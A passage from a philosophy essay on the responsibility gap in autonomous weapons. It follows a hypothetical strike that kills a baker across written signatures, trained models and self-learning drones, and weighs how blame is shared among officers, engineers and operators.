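### The baker's van: officers write the signature

A hypothetical strike can help test these arguments. An armed group moves supplies by van through a farming district at night. At four in the morning, a missile hits a van that matches the army's target signature and kills the driver, a baker delivering bread.

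Suppose a colonel's staff wrote a target signature covering any van that stops at three or more farms between midnight and five and unloads sacks or crates at each. A military lawyer approved it. An operator watched a van, confirmed each feature and fired. The staff had never asked local farmers, who could have told them who else drives around the district at night.

There is no responsibility gap in this case because the colonel, like Matthias's programmer who writes every instruction, could read the whole rule and change any part of it. People may still blame the operator, who is the person closest to the death and the only one whose action everybody can picture. That would be unfair if he saw only a van and some crates. But if he saw the driver handing loaves to a woman at her door, he had a reason to stop and bears some of the blame.

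Simpson and Müller's approach runs into a difficulty even if the colonel's staff did estimate the danger to civilians. Suppose the district has 100,000 residents, and raids by soldiers would kill about ten civilians a year, spread evenly over the population. Strikes based on the signature would kill only six, but five of them would be among the 200 people who drive at night for a living. The drivers' risk of being killed would rise from one in 10,000 a year to one in 40, while almost everyone else's would fall.

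Simpson and Müller would probably object to this themselves. They reject policies that make a minority less safe in order to save more lives overall, and they want people who impose a risk to be able to justify it to each person who bears it. The baker therefore has a complaint against the staff even though the average risk has fallen. A signature always concentrates its errors on people who resemble the target, so the average risk across the population is the wrong standard.

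The family of a civilian killed in a signature strike cannot tell from his death alone whether the strikes were within the tolerance level for civilian deaths. Simpson and Müller make the same point about an anti-malarial drug that may cause hallucinations. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug is safe enough, because that depends on how many others took it and what happened to them. For strikes based on a signature, only the army could have those numbers, and it may not have collected them.

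### The baker's van: a model learns the signature

In the next version, the rule comes from a model trained on labeled examples, and no person writes it. Analysts label recordings of several hundred journeys as supply runs or ordinary traffic. Their instructions are to label a journey a supply run if the van stops at the house of a known member of the group, even though it may be delivering bread to the member's family. Engineers train the model on these labels and report that 90% of its matches are correct, judged by the same labels. A commander who is short of targets lowers the score required for a match from 0.90 to 0.80. The model gives the baker's van a score of 0.84, and an operator approves the match.

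If the labels had been more careful, the van would have scored 0.70.

| Labels | Van's score | Threshold of 0.90 | Threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | Not attacked | Not attacked |
| Loose | 0.84 | Not attacked | Attacked |

The baker dies in only one of the four cases, where the labels are worse and the commander has lowered the threshold. Better labels or an unchanged threshold would have saved him, so the commander and the people responsible for the labels can each truthfully point to the other's part in his death. This excuses neither of them, because they are only identifying something else that also had to go wrong.

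Ignorance is a better excuse. The analysts followed instructions, and perhaps no one told them that the army would use their labels to choose whom to kill. The commander may not have realised that the 90% figure measured only agreement with loose labels. The operator saw a van and a number. Matthias points out that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do, which describes the operator's position well.

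The gap argument is stronger here than for the written signature, because nobody chose to target vans that stop at houses before dawn, and nobody can read such a rule in the model's weights. But the model does not change after training, so the engineers could have tested it on recordings of bakers, milk collectors and midwives and discovered that it flagged them, even if they didn't understand why. Nobody knew about the fault because nobody had looked for it, which is carelessness rather than a lack of control.

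Robillard's reply is less helpful here. The model may well carry out its makers' decisions, but those decisions were hundreds of labels, an instruction, a choice of test and a threshold, and none of them was a decision to attack bakers. Saying that the makers are responsible does not establish which of them are, or for how much.

Control over risk is still a basis for holding the commander responsible, because lowering the threshold meant accepting more errors. But he thought the risk was much smaller than it was. He is responsible for the larger risk only if he should have found out about it, which depends on what he ought to have asked.

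Simpson and Müller argue that a system can be far too dangerous even when everyone involved meets their own standard. The analysts could agree with each other on 95% of the labels, the engineers could reach their target of 90%, and the operator could check every match. A bridge inspector would look at the whole bridge, but in this case nobody tests the whole system, from the labels to the missile.

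Blame is again likely to fall on the operator, whose name is on the approval. The commander could also use the model to avoid blame. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this the most pressing ethical risk of such systems, ahead of any question about the moral standing of machines. He fears that commanders, under pressure to act faster than rivals such as China, will use the systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. If that happens, the commander has helped create the responsibility gap and should not benefit from it.

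### The baker's van: a weapon that keeps learning

In the last version, the army sends a group of armed drones to patrol the district for a month. They select and attack vans without anyone approving the match, and update their shared software after every strike. Several of the vans they destroy in the first weeks are carrying generators that are still warm, so the software learns to favour vans with a warm load. The baker's van fits that pattern because its loaves have just come out of the oven.

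Nobody chose this pattern or knew about it, and nobody could reasonably have been expected to predict it. Matthias's argument is strongest in this case. It is less clear that Sparrow's is too, although he also describes machines that learn from experience. The drones have found a correlation between heat and confirmed strikes, but it would be a stretch to say they have reasons of their own. If they are merely unpredictable, Sparrow's own comparison with artillery implies that the officer who sent them is responsible.

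Under Simpson and Müller's approach, that officer no longer has a defence. Any test before the patrol measured software that the drones have since replaced, so nobody can show that the drones are less dangerous to civilians than soldiers would be. Without that evidence, using them was not permissible, and the people who deployed them are at fault, as adults are when they arm children.

The commander also has much less control over risk. If he sends the drones over empty desert for an hour, he has a fairly good idea of what they could do. If he sends them over a farming district for a month, he controls little more than whether something happens. Robillard would have to identify the decision that the drones were carrying out when they attacked a warm van, and the only likely candidate is the decision to let them learn from their own strikes.

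Under all three replies, someone can still be responsible for sending out drones that go on learning, but not for the particular pattern that led to the baker's death.

The philosopher Miller (2025) does not think learning always removes human control. The danger may be low if the weapon cannot update itself during a mission, carries a small warhead, has a short range and operates where civilians left long ago. If the drones could not learn during the patrol, this case would be the same as the previous one, in which testers could at least have found the fault.

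### Deploying a proxy known to be poor

If the fault lies in the decision to deploy, it may not matter that nobody foresaw the warm bread. Miller argues that machines cannot recognise moral facts such as innocence and can only follow non-moral proxies for them, such as a rule to shoot only at two-legged figures that carry weapons, wear a certain uniform and are not close to others. He doubts that any such proxy will reliably track the moral facts. He holds politicians and commanders who knew this, or should have known it, responsible for the unjust deaths that follow, and says that designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. Royakkers and Olsthoorn, in *Lethal Military Robots*, also consider what people should have known when tracing responsibility through the chain of command.

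Matthias allows for this in a footnote about one of his examples, a learning lift that strands an executive and makes him miss a meeting. He does not think the manufacturer is responsible for the lift's mistake, but says it may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but it is probably the main one for the baker's family, who want to know why anyone exposed the baker to the weapon.

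It is hard to decide what counts as a poor proxy. Knowing that some errors will occur cannot be enough for blame, or every general who orders an offensive would deserve it. Those who set the criteria must instead be at fault for using a proxy that is worse than the alternatives, or for not finding out how bad it is. By this standard the colonel's staff are clearly at fault, because they never asked who drives at night. The commander who lowered the threshold is at fault if he could have asked what the 90% figure measured and did not. The case against the officer who sent out the learning drones is stronger, because he must have known that nobody could give him a reliable figure.

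The training objective can increase the engineers' fault. If they know that warmth or stops at night are only loosely connected with the armed group, and still train the system to find as many matches as possible, they are training it to exploit that weak connection, even if they don't know which innocent people it will find.

If the wrong lies entirely in the decision to deploy, as this reply holds, two officers who take the same risk on the same evidence are equally to blame, even if only one of them kills an innocent person. Suppose they send identical drones over neighbouring districts, and the drones kill a baker working at night in one district but nobody innocent in the other. Many people would find it hard to accept that the officers are equally to blame, and Sparrow's demand that someone answer for each death suggests that he would too. But blaming only the officer whose drones killed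 the baker would make his guilt depend on whether a baker happened to be at work. It seems more reasonable to blame both officers for the risk, and to require the one whose drones killed the baker to explain himself to the family.

### Blame that many people share

Even if investigators could trace every fault, the faults might be too minor to match the seriousness of the death. In the case of the trained model, an analyst labelled too quickly, an engineer reused those labels to test the model, and a lawyer did not ask how it worked. Any of these might lead to a reprimand in an ordinary office. If 40 people split the blame for the baker's death equally, each bears one-fortieth of it, and nobody bears anything like responsibility for killing a man.

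Miller instead thinks that responsibility for a strike is shared. He describes a soldier who reports that a man is burying a bomb, analysts who confirm it from drone video, a commander who gives the order and an operator who fires. Each is responsible for his own part and, jointly with the others, for the killing. This is plausible, since if two people push a car off a cliff with someone inside, each is responsible for the whole killing, not half of it.

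On Miller's account, people act jointly only if each intentionally does his part, believing that together they will achieve an end they share. The drone crew in his example meets this condition. An analyst who thinks she is labelling footage for a traffic survey does not, and whoever hid the purpose from her should bear her part of the blame. If a strike kills a baker who matched the signature, nobody in the chain intended to kill a baker. If they are jointly responsible for his death, it must be because they were careless together, each relying on a check that nobody was making, as each could have discovered.

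The same carelessness is more serious when more depends on it. Mislabelling a journey matters far more when the label helps an army decide whom to kill than when it is used in a traffic survey. Anyone who knew the purpose of the work had a strong reason to be careful, so they may be much more at fault than the small lapse suggests.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about punishing officers for things they did not control, because the person would have agreed to be held responsible. But the proposal works only if accepting responsibility has consequences. General McKenzie said he was fully responsible for the Kabul strike, but the Pentagon disciplined no one.

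Another way to keep blame traceable is to decide beforehand who must prevent the error. Miller argues that institutions can close responsibility gaps by designing roles that create duties nobody had before. An army could, for example, name one officer to measure each signature's error rate, including for groups such as night drivers, and give her the power to withdraw signatures. Any change to the labels, the threshold or the software would need her approval. After the baker's death, investigators could ask whether she had measured the risk to people like him and what she did about it. A failure on her part would be more than a slight fault, because preventing such deaths was her job.

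The person in this role could also become a scapegoat. If the army gave her 500 signatures to review and no power to refuse any, the nearest human would again be blamed, though at a higher rank. If she did have that power, she would have to refuse drones that keep learning, because she could not measure the errors of software that keeps changing.

The person who approves a target signature might consult local people, reduce errors as far as the technology allowed, and still approve one that later matched an innocent man with very unusual habits and led to his death. Simpson and Müller would say that nobody is to blame. They also think a company that justifiably sells a useful drug may owe compensation to the patients it harms, and by the same reasoning the army could owe compensation to the man's family.
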